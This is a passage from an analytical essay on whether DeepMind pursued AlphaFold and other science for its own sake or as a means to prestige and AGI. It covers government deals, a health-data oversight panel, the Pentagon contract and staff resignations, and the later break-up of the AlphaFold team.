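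Hassabis had come to see his own role in a similar way. According to The Wire's reviewers, he concedes in *The Infinity Machine* that he no longer relies on the formal safety bodies he once championed and will instead try to be present when people make the decisions. He stopped running DeepMind 22 months after winning the Nobel. He can still be present as its chairman, but anyone who worried less about AGI because a Nobel laureate was in charge of building it at Google no longer has that reassurance.

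### The British memorandum

DeepMind has also cited AlphaFold in its dealings with governments. In December 2025 the company and the British government announced a partnership on science, education, public services and AI security. In *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government*, Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared DeepMind's scientific tools to the microscope and gave AlphaFold as their example, writing that it had helped almost 190,000 UK researchers study subjects such as crop resilience and antimicrobial resistance.

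The UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, a press release published the next day, makes the same comparison and gives the same two examples. Both texts promise help with "problems of unprecedented complexity". Either one side borrowed from the other or they wrote the passage together. The government left out the figure of 190,000, which counts people who have used AlphaFold, not the crops or drugs that resulted from it.

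AlphaFold featured in the publicity for the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) but does not appear in the memorandum itself, which Hassabis signed with Liz Kendall, the technology secretary. DeepMind promised British scientists priority access to newer tools, including AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. It also agreed to explore a version of Gemini for government departments and to develop another for England's national curriculum. The company and the government therefore tried to justify a partnership that was partly about a commercial chatbot by publicising a famous and freely available scientific tool.

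There is less reason to think that DeepMind's science persuaded ministers. They wanted growth, and the press release mentions a £5bn investment by Google in Britain as well as AI that would cut bureaucracy. Britain had also signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI earlier that year, though neither company had a result comparable to AlphaFold, so such a result was evidently not required.

The memorandum covers AGI as well as science. One of its stated aims is to prepare Britain for "transformative AI". DeepMind agreed to share signs of accelerating AI progress with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and to give the institute priority access to its own models. These commitments are useful, and they concern the subject that AlphaFold is said to draw attention away from. But the memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, so DeepMind could stop honouring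 them at any time.

Some British politicians had already criticised the company. In August 2025 lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust over a late safety report, as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) recounts. Google had released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, the document describing a model and its safety tests, and critics said this appeared to break several public pledges. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was keeping its commitments and that the AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model.

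Ministers signed the memorandum less than four months later. This is weak evidence that fame protects companies from consequences, because the lawmakers who complained were not the ministers who signed, and a late report would have been a minor reason to refuse the whole partnership.

### Patients' data and a panel without votes

DeepMind's first serious trouble with the public came in health care, and it tested whether prestige would protect the company. In February 2016, a month before the match in Seoul, the company set up DeepMind Health under Suleyman. He wanted to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, and Hodson reported that DeepMind would earn a fee based on its performance.

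Streams needed sensitive patient data, so Suleyman created an Independent Review Panel of eminent people from British health care and technology. The information commissioner, who enforces Britain's data-protection law, later found that one partner hospital had broken the law in handling patient data. The finding was against the hospital, not DeepMind. Suleyman had still signed agreements with four large NHS hospitals by the end of 2017. AlphaGo's fame may have helped him keep the hospitals' confidence, or they may just have wanted the software.

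Mike Bracken quit the panel in December 2017 because he feared it was more "window-dressing" than genuine oversight, according to several people who knew about his departure. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board without working for it, and Suleyman had scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson told Hodson that the company had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, said it had delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

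Huppert was right that his panel could tell the public what it learned, which company directors usually cannot do. But the panel could not vote against a decision, as directors can. This mattered in November 2018, when Google took over DeepMind Health. Suleyman had written two years earlier that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and the panel had no way to hold Google to that.

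DeepMind told Hodson that none of its contracts had yet moved to Google and that they would move only with the hospitals' consent. It added that making Streams a Google service would not allow Google to use the data for its other products. This was a real safeguard, but it was narrower than Suleyman's promise, because the data in Streams would be associated with a Google service if Streams became one.

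Mallaby shares some of Bracken's pessimism. According to the review in The Wire, his book counts the panel among a series of failed attempts to govern AI, alongside OpenAI's non-profit board and the international summit at Bletchley Park. This seems right about the panel's power but a little harsh on its members, whose job was to oversee a hospital alert system and who never had any say over who owned it.

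DeepMind's fame did not stop the press from criticising it or angry staff from leaving. Landmark results could hardly have reassured patients worried about who held their medical records. The medical records episode is weaker evidence of how people saw the AGI programme, because those who distrusted Google with the records might still have admired its research.

### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon

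After an outcry over Project Maven, a defence contract, Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, four months after Hassabis's Nobel. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, as Nolan reported.

More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter urging Sundar Pichai to reconsider the deal. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, dismissed the contract's restrictions as "meaningless weasel words" and said the decision made him "incredibly ashamed" to be associated with the laboratory. In May a group of staff in London launched a union drive, the first formal attempt to unionise a leading AI laboratory.

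Alex Turner's account of his resignation is the most detailed. He had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight methods that he thought Google could offer the Pentagon instead. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and Turner says it languished there until Google signed. Senior managers had insisted to him that Google would not sign. Turner admits that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations, but Google's signing and his decision to leave over it are public.

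Turner complains more broadly that people with strong reputations for ethics would not use them. He asked many of them for help, inside and outside Google, and nearly all declined. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, publicly supported Anthropic in its legal fight with the Pentagon, but Turner doubts that he tried to stop Google's own deal. If Turner is right, DeepMind's and Google's prestige did little to help employees who wanted to hold the company to its principles.

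Google answered that it was "proud" to belong to a group of AI companies supporting national security. *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) quotes a statement in which a spokesperson said Google remained committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The statement leaves Google to decide what oversight is appropriate, and a commitment to a consensus is much weaker than a ban written into a contract. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, and said it would negotiate in good faith.

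The company could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, and that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its restrictions. OpenAI and xAI signed theirs without a Nobel laureate at the top, which undermines one version of the legitimacy claim, that Google needed the prestige of DeepMind's science to make its military work acceptable.

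For some staff, the science made the defence work harder to accept. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. She resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said DeepMind had been "a dream company" with an "aura" of research, where she could work near "real scientists". That aura helped attract her, and it also led her to hold her employer to a high standard.

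Liguori also attacked the argument from AlphaFold in her farewell letter, although she did not name AlphaFold. She wrote that she could imagine a world in which AI cleaned up power grids and protected ecosystems, but "it's not this world", and that kind of AI was not the general-purpose AI DeepMind was racing to build. She had worked on one of the beneficial uses and did not think it justified the rest.

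René Mayrhofer, a senior figure in Android security, resigned from Google over its military ties too. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* reports that he also objected to Google's retreat from its environmental commitments. He had not worked at DeepMind, so his departure is better evidence about Google's reputation than about the laboratory's. Most people stayed, and Nolan wrote that the Pentagon deal went largely unnoticed by many employees.

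### Leaving over AGI itself

Someone could oppose weapons contracts and still support AGI, but several people who left DeepMind in 2026 objected to the pursuit of powerful AI itself. Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who left in July, warned in September that AI could become uncontrollable and had "the potential to kill us all", according to Jamaica Observer's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reported that Josh Engels, another researcher, had also resigned and thought advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years.

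Robert O'Callahan, who worked on chips to make AI faster and cheaper to run, resigned later that month. He told colleagues in his resignation letter that he thought AI was already advancing too fast. 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, says he did not regard catastrophe as certain. But he thought the risk was probably high enough that pursuing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in the near future was inherently irresponsible. He also said he had seen no solid evidence that people were exaggerating the danger to raise share prices or shut out competitors. Google declined to comment.

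These departures show that scientific success did not reassure everyone who saw it up close. They are weak evidence of what the public thought, since the public knows much less about AI and was the main audience for the landmarks. People who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. DeepMind's fame probably brought their warnings wider coverage, since newspapers in Jamaica and India would have had less reason to report an engineer leaving an obscure company.

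O'Callahan (2025) had earlier written about the colleagues who stayed, in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025*. In late 2025, while still at DeepMind, he spent three weeks visiting its offices around the world and asking people about unemployment, human irrelevance and extinction. He wrote that most believed AGI was coming quickly and generally doubted that it would be good for humanity overall. He could not recall meeting anyone who was strongly confident that the world would avoid disaster and be glad of AGI.

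They carried on because they believed AGI was inevitable, and that if DeepMind didn't build it, someone else would and would probably do it worse. Hassabis's public argument is quite different and rests on the benefits to science and medicine. O'Callahan does not say how many people he spoke to. He already expected AI to be disastrous and raised the subject himself, which may have encouraged colleagues to agree with him or to dwell on the dangers. He had also heard that some of the people most opposed to AI had left, which would have made the remaining staff look more content than DeepMind's researchers had once been.

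## Whether the science was an end or a means

DeepMind's science could have brought in researchers, money and goodwill without anyone having chosen it for that purpose. The strong version of the charge is that Hassabis and his colleagues chose it mainly for that purpose. Defenders reply that Hassabis wanted to use AI for science before he was famous, that AlphaFold was worth building whatever his motives, that DeepMind lost ground in the AI race because it preferred science, and that its researchers learned methods they needed for AGI from the landmark projects.

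### What Hassabis wanted before he was famous

In *Google's Intelligence Designer*, a December 2014 profile in *MIT Technology Review*, Hassabis predicted that AI would "really accelerate progress in solving disease". Few people outside the field had heard of DeepMind at the time. Lazzaro (2024), in *Nobel win for Google DeepMind cofounder shows progress towards vision of 'AI scientists'*, quotes another passage from the profile, in which the reporter found him more excited by "AI scientists" than by improving Google's products. These programs would generate and test hypotheses about disease. He gave no details, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis aims to create 'artificial intelligence scientists'*, and acknowledged that DeepMind was still playing Atari games.

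These remarks are better evidence than most of what Hassabis has said about his motives, because he made them 15 months before the match in Seoul and almost ten years before the Nobel. He can't have been revising the story to fit those successes. His interest in Foldit, the protein-folding game, began earlier, in 2009, but he gave Fortune his account of it in 2020, when he had just succeeded with proteins.

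Hassabis was consistent in March 2016, when he gave The Verge an interview the morning after AlphaGo's first win. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, Byford asked him how people and robots would interact. Hassabis replied that he didn't think much about robotics and was really excited about using AI for science. He described AI research assistants that would find patterns in huge amounts of data, and hoped one would help discover a new particle at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where he had recently given a talk.

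A few days later Hassabis took his filmed walk with David Silver. "I thought we could do that before," he said of protein folding, according to Kahn, which suggests the match gave him confidence in an idea he already had. Mallaby sets the scene on a Seoul street at midnight. The Wire's reviewers thought the scene captured Hassabis's restlessness, though they warned that Mallaby's admiration for him sometimes tips into advocacy. His admiration matters less here because a film crew recorded the conversation.

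Critics can answer that Hassabis knew about the crew, and that he had just learned how much attention a famous problem could bring. As he arrived for his interview with Byford, a Google representative told him that more than 3,300 articles about him had appeared in Korean overnight. He also told Byford, when talking about games, that DeepMind took an interest in things only if they were "on the main track of our research program". If the same rule applied to proteins, AlphaFold had to serve the AGI programme somehow.

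If Hassabis wanted AGI for the sake of science, as Mallaby believes, he had a scientific reason to put AGI ahead of any single problem, and to pick problems whose solution would help him build it. The 2014 interview fits this account well, because an "AI scientist" that thought up its own hypotheses would have to be far more general than AlphaFold. His early statements make it very unlikely that he was only pretending to care about science, but they don't explain why he chose proteins.

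### What AlphaFold has been good for

Many biologists use AlphaFold without caring why DeepMind built it. In *AlphaFold*, a post for the system's fifth anniversary, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) reported that the free database held more than 200 million predicted structures and that more than 3 million researchers had used it, over a million of them in low- and middle-income countries. In *Five years on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why science may be AI's killer app*, Kahn (2025) put the totals at 240 million predictions and 3.3 million users.

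The number of AlphaFold users is less impressive than it looks. In 2023 Hassabis told Patel that a million researchers had used it, which he thought was nearly every biologist in the world. If he was right, most of today's users are not professional biologists, and many may be students who looked up a protein or two. The paper counts are also loose. DeepMind and Kahn both give a total of 200,000, but DeepMind says these papers used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods, while Kahn wrote only that AlphaFold had contributed to them "directly or indirectly".

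DeepMind also claimed that the predictions achieved what would have taken hundreds of millions of years in the laboratory. That is consistent with an estimate by researchers at the University of Toronto that determining one structure by X-ray crystallography takes about a year and costs $120,000. At that rate, 200 million structures would take 200 million years of work and cost $24 trillion. But these totals greatly overstate what AlphaFold has saved, because nobody would have paid for all that work and a prediction is not always as good as a measurement.

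Individual results are more persuasive. Moult found AlphaFold 2's scores in the 2020 contest so hard to believe that he wondered whether DeepMind had seen the answers. He asked Andrei Lupas, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, to try the program on a protein whose structure Lupas had failed to solve for almost a decade. Nobody knew the structure, so it could not have leaked. Lupas told Kahn that when he used the prediction to interpret his old X-ray data, the structure "just fell out within half an hour".

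Scientists have since used AlphaFold to help work out the shape of apoB100, the central protein in "bad" cholesterol, which had been too large and complicated to map. Others have used it to find a previously unknown group of proteins that sperm need to fertilise an egg. The Innovation Growth Lab, in an analysis that DeepMind describes as independent, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. That would mean the program has helped laboratory work more than it has replaced it. But the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold may have been growing faster anyway, so the result depends on how well the analysis accounted for that.

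AlphaFold has substantial known limits. In *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, the structural biologist Paul Adams says, "AlphaFold changed everything and nothing." AlphaFold gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, and Kahn reported that only about 36% of its predictions for human proteins rate as high-confidence, compared with 73% for *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. The lower figure matters more for medicine, which needs the human proteins. Some proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, which neither AI nor laboratory imaging can describe well. AlphaFold also can't simulate how a protein changes over time or behaves inside a cell.

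The gap between promise and results is widest in medicine. In 2020 Kahn wrote that AlphaFold could cut years and hundreds of millions of dollars from the development of a drug. Five years later he wrote that its effect on drug discovery was difficult to assess. His best example was a study that used AlphaFold to identify two existing drugs that might treat Chagas disease, a parasitic illness that kills more than 10,000 people a year. Isomorphic Labs had not announced any of the drugs it was designing, and no other company could use AlphaFold 3 commercially.

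AlphaFold's value also depends on how soon someone else would have built it. In 2020 the rival teams' best predictions were improving by about five points a year on CASP's 100-point scale, and at that pace they would have needed three or four years to catch up. Giving an entire field a head start of a few years is a large contribution. Without DeepMind the wait might have been longer, because the rivals were improving partly by adopting methods like those of the first AlphaFold.

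Critics can concede all of this, since even a project chosen purely for prestige can be useful. The reply answers people who think DeepMind's motives taint its science, but it has little bearing on what those motives were.

The decision to give AlphaFold 2 away is a little more evidence about motive. In November 2020 Hassabis told Kahn that DeepMind was considering a commercial product or partnership, and that the system should be "hugely useful" to large drug companies. DeepMind released the program and its predictions free the following summer. According to Scientific American, this caused friction inside Google because AlphaFold brought prestige but little direct revenue. Hassabis therefore gave up some money and some favour with Google to put the tool in scientists' hands. But this doesn't settle the question, because free release was also the best way to win prestige, and Isomorphic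 Labs kept a commercial route open.

### The late turn to language models

Defenders argue that if DeepMind had been using science as cover for AGI, it would not have let science slow its progress towards AGI. DeepMind did fall behind. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, around 2019 it underestimated scaling laws, the regular improvement in language models as developers make them larger and use more data and computing power. OpenAI took them seriously and built the models that led to ChatGPT.

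AlphaFold can hardly have caused the delay. Its team was small, and moving all its people and chips to language models would not have closed the gap with OpenAI. DeepMind was putting far more effort into agents that learned by trial and error, often in games, because it believed such agents were the way to AGI.

TheWrap's *Can Demis Hassabis Save Google?* describes a dinner at the home of Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist who became one of DeepMind's first investors, around the time Hassabis had the idea for the company. Hassabis already believed that games could stand in for the real world as a training ground for AI.

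His reason was what AI researchers call the grounding problem. A program of the 1990s might store the sentence "a dog has legs" but be unable to connect the word "legs" to anything in a picture of a dog. Hassabis concluded that a machine would have to learn what words mean by acting in the world, or in something like a game. "That was the first thing I misjudged," he says in *The Infinity Machine*. He now thinks language carries more knowledge of the world than he realised, partly because language models get feedback from people, who have experienced the world directly.

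This admission is the critics' best answer to the argument from sacrifice. A sacrifice is evidence of someone's priorities only if they knew they were making it. Hassabis held back on language models because he thought they were the wrong way to build AGI, not for the sake of biology, and he was working on the approach he thought was right. The mistake was easy to make in 2019, when, as Mallaby puts it, OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely count to five.

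The mistake still supports the defenders' case a little. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence", while Ilya Sutskever loved OpenAI because it revered engineers. A company that acted scientific only to impress outsiders would probably not have let the act affect its judgement about how to reach its main goal. DeepMind's leaders seem to have sincerely believed, to their disadvantage, that clever ideas mattered more than scale.

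It is less clear how far behind DeepMind fell. Hassabis told Patel that when ChatGPT came out, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had language models with roughly the same capabilities, and that the surprise was the public's appetite for them. If so, DeepMind had largely caught up technically by late 2022 and was mainly late in offering a product. He had an obvious interest in saying this to a journalist. He sounded more alarmed in private, telling Mallaby "this is wartime" five months after ChatGPT's release.

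The LessWrong reviewer thinks the problem is that Hassabis has two competing ambitions. In Mallaby's portrait, he wants to surpass Newton and Einstein, but he also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel on whom humanity's survival depends. The reviewer thinks that being Ender is a full-time job and that Hassabis is wrong to attempt both. This is close to the defenders' argument, although the reviewer means it as a criticism. It is also hard to reconcile with the strong version of the charge, that his science always served the Ender mission.

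### What passed from Go to Gemini

DeepMind's defenders can also argue that the landmark projects served AGI in a respectable way, by producing methods that researchers later used in general models. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), an essay for the tenth anniversary of the match in Seoul, traces these methods from AlphaGo to Gemini, and the early part of that path is easy to follow.

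AlphaGo had first learned from human games, and Hassabis told Byford in 2016 that DeepMind would soon try leaving them out. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves instead and became stronger than AlphaGo. Its successor, AlphaZero, taught itself Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by the same method, given only the rules, and within hours it was playing chess better than any human.

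DeepMind then applied the method to mathematics. A computer can check whether a proof written in a formal language is correct, just as it can check who won a game of Go. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's way of searching through possible moves and learning from the ones that worked. In 2024, AlphaProof and another DeepMind system together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

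The last step, from AlphaProof to Gemini, matters most for AGI and is the vaguest in Hassabis's account. He wrote that Gemini's gold medal came from an approach "inspired by AlphaGo" and that the latest models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He was writing an anniversary essay and had every reason to present the connection as direct. OpenAI has also trained its models by reinforcement learning without having built AlphaGo, though its researchers could read DeepMind's papers. Even so, AlphaProof is a concrete link, and the work on Go plainly gave DeepMind experience that later proved useful for general models. Its leaders had a good technical reason to work on games, so critics can explain AlphaGo without citing prestige as a motive.

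AlphaFold is different because most of its general ideas came from other AI research. Kahn reported that DeepMind solved the protein problem with a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. Google researchers had introduced it in 2017 for translating text. DeepMind added many protein-specific methods, such as ways of reasoning about geometry and about how related proteins evolve, but these are of little use in a chatbot. AlphaFold's clearest technical descendants are other biological tools, including AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a small genetic change is likely to cause disease.

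Hassabis wrote that DeepMind's scientific models are "highly specialized", and that a general model that needed a protein's structure could call on AlphaFold, much as a person uses a calculator. Jumper told Kahn that chatbots built on AlphaFold were "not that interesting". He was more excited about using language models to read the whole scientific literature and come up with new hypotheses.

The argument from shared method therefore works well for AlphaGo but poorly for AlphaFold. If AlphaFold gave the AGI programme little technology, DeepMind must have had another reason to spend more than four years on it. It may have wanted prestige, as critics say, or thought the problem was worth solving, as defenders say. It may also have wanted to show that AI could do something useful outside games, a motive that falls between those two.

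### The end of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other projects over the previous year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some now worked on systems built around Gemini, others on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, and some had transferred to Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the authors who had worked full-time for DeepMind had left the company entirely.

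Zeki found a larger share, reporting that 13 of 29 authors had left DeepMind. The two counts may cover different papers, and Zeki may have included people who moved to Isomorphic Labs among those who left.

Jumper, one of the company's two Nobel laureates in chemistry, was helping to improve software for programmers in his last assignment before he left for Anthropic. He and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler had joined "Code Strike", a group that Google had assembled to catch up with its rivals in AI coding.

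Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on grand challenges, with a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind now also wants to build Gemini-based systems that assist scientists in many fields and eventually automate parts of their research.

A few months earlier, Kohli had described the old strategy as if DeepMind still followed it. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay for *Daedalus*, Kohli (2026) wrote that DeepMind picks fundamental problems, assembles teams with varied expertise, and keeps working until the breakthrough comes. He added that members of his team were trying to predict how proteins change shape. He ended by looking ahead to more open-ended AI systems, and he may have written the essay long before it appeared.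 But a reader would not have guessed from it that DeepMind was dispersing its best-known team of this kind.

A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American in August that many of the moves had happened more than a year before. This makes the break-up look less like a sudden decision, but it also puts those moves closer to the Nobel Prize, since they must have happened before August 2025, at most ten months after the award. Any that came before the award would count against the idea that DeepMind was waiting for the prize. Without dates, the spokesperson's statement is weak evidence either way. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* makes the sequence look more damning than it was by putting the report less than a year after the prize, when the gap was about 21 months.

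The critics think DeepMind dropped the science once it had served its purpose. In their view, AlphaFold had won the biggest prize available, further work on proteins would bring less attention, and Google needed talented people for Gemini. Moult's point that related problems remain unsolved gives this view some support, because a company that cared about proteins for their own sake still had plenty to do.

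But Moult did not draw that conclusion. He called the break-up "not surprising", because DeepMind had chosen a well-defined problem and solved it. "What's the next mission?" he asked, putting himself in the company's position. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group developed some of the ideas that led to AlphaFold, said she would have done "exactly the same". Neither works for DeepMind, and both know the field better than most people who have commented on the decision. Moult also doubted that the break-up would do much harm, since researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work.

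Defenders can add that general models were the plan from the beginning. Hassabis was talking about AI scientists in 2014, and a Gemini-based system that proposes hypotheses is much closer to that idea than AlphaFold was. DeepMind also kept working on proteins after its success with AlphaFold 2 in 2020. Jumper said then that the team would next work on how proteins interact with other molecules, and it did, releasing AlphaFold 3 four years later. Critics can reply that DeepMind had yet to win the Nobel, but the prize was for AlphaFold 2, so DeepMind did not need AlphaFold 3 to win it.

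DeepMind has not given up science either. *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence* (Lubroth, 2026) listed fusion, materials, weather and quantum computing among the subjects Kohli's unit was working on that May. The AlphaFold database is still free, and EMBL, the European laboratory whose bioinformatics institute hosts it, has announced that the partnership will continue. Maintaining a database brings little publicity, so this counts slightly in DeepMind's favour, though closing one that 3 million people have used would be very embarrassing.

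### What would tell the two readings apart

The break-up is weak evidence, because it was likely under either reading. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two readings equally likely, and puts the chance of a break-up at 90% if the science was a means and 80% if it was an end and the team had simply finished. Learning of the break-up should raise their probability for the critics' reading from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who considers the break-up strong evidence has to explain why a company that valued science for its own sake would have kept the team together.

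A third explanation, unrelated to Hassabis's motives, is that Google was behind in language models and needed its best people to catch up. When Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis that August, he told staff in a memo quoted by Axios that his "primary focus" was delivering the plans for Gemini. Google might have moved the AlphaFold researchers for this reason even if Hassabis had chosen proteins in 2016 purely out of curiosity. The decisions of 2025 and 2026 are therefore better evidence of Google's current priorities than of Hassabis's original motives.

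The most useful evidence would date from 2016, when DeepMind chose the problem. Planning documents might show which other problems the company considered, and whether it rejected a more valuable one for being less famous. A memo that justified the protein project by its likely effect on Google's executives or on recruitment would be strong evidence for the strong version. A memo that discussed only the science and the available data would be weaker evidence against it, because people don't always write down their less noble reasons.

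DeepMind could also publish when members of the AlphaFold team moved and who asked for the moves. The critics' reading would become more likely if most of them left for Gemini in the months after the Nobel, on their managers' orders, and less likely if they left gradually as AlphaFold 3 neared completion or asked to work on something new, as Jumper's remarks about language models suggest some might have. It would also help to know how much computing power DeepMind has given to science that doesn't use Gemini, especially in years when the company was short of it.

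Outsiders will be able to test DeepMind's motives by watching how it treats unfashionable problems. Biologists badly want to predict how proteins move, but the problem has no contest as famous as CASP's original one and probably won't lead to an early Nobel. Kohli wrote in early 2026 that his team was working on it. If DeepMind keeps paying for that work and gives the results away, it will be hard to argue that it only ever wanted prestige. Critics will have a stronger case than the break-up gives them if the work quietly stops, though Google's hurry to improve Gemini could also be the reason.
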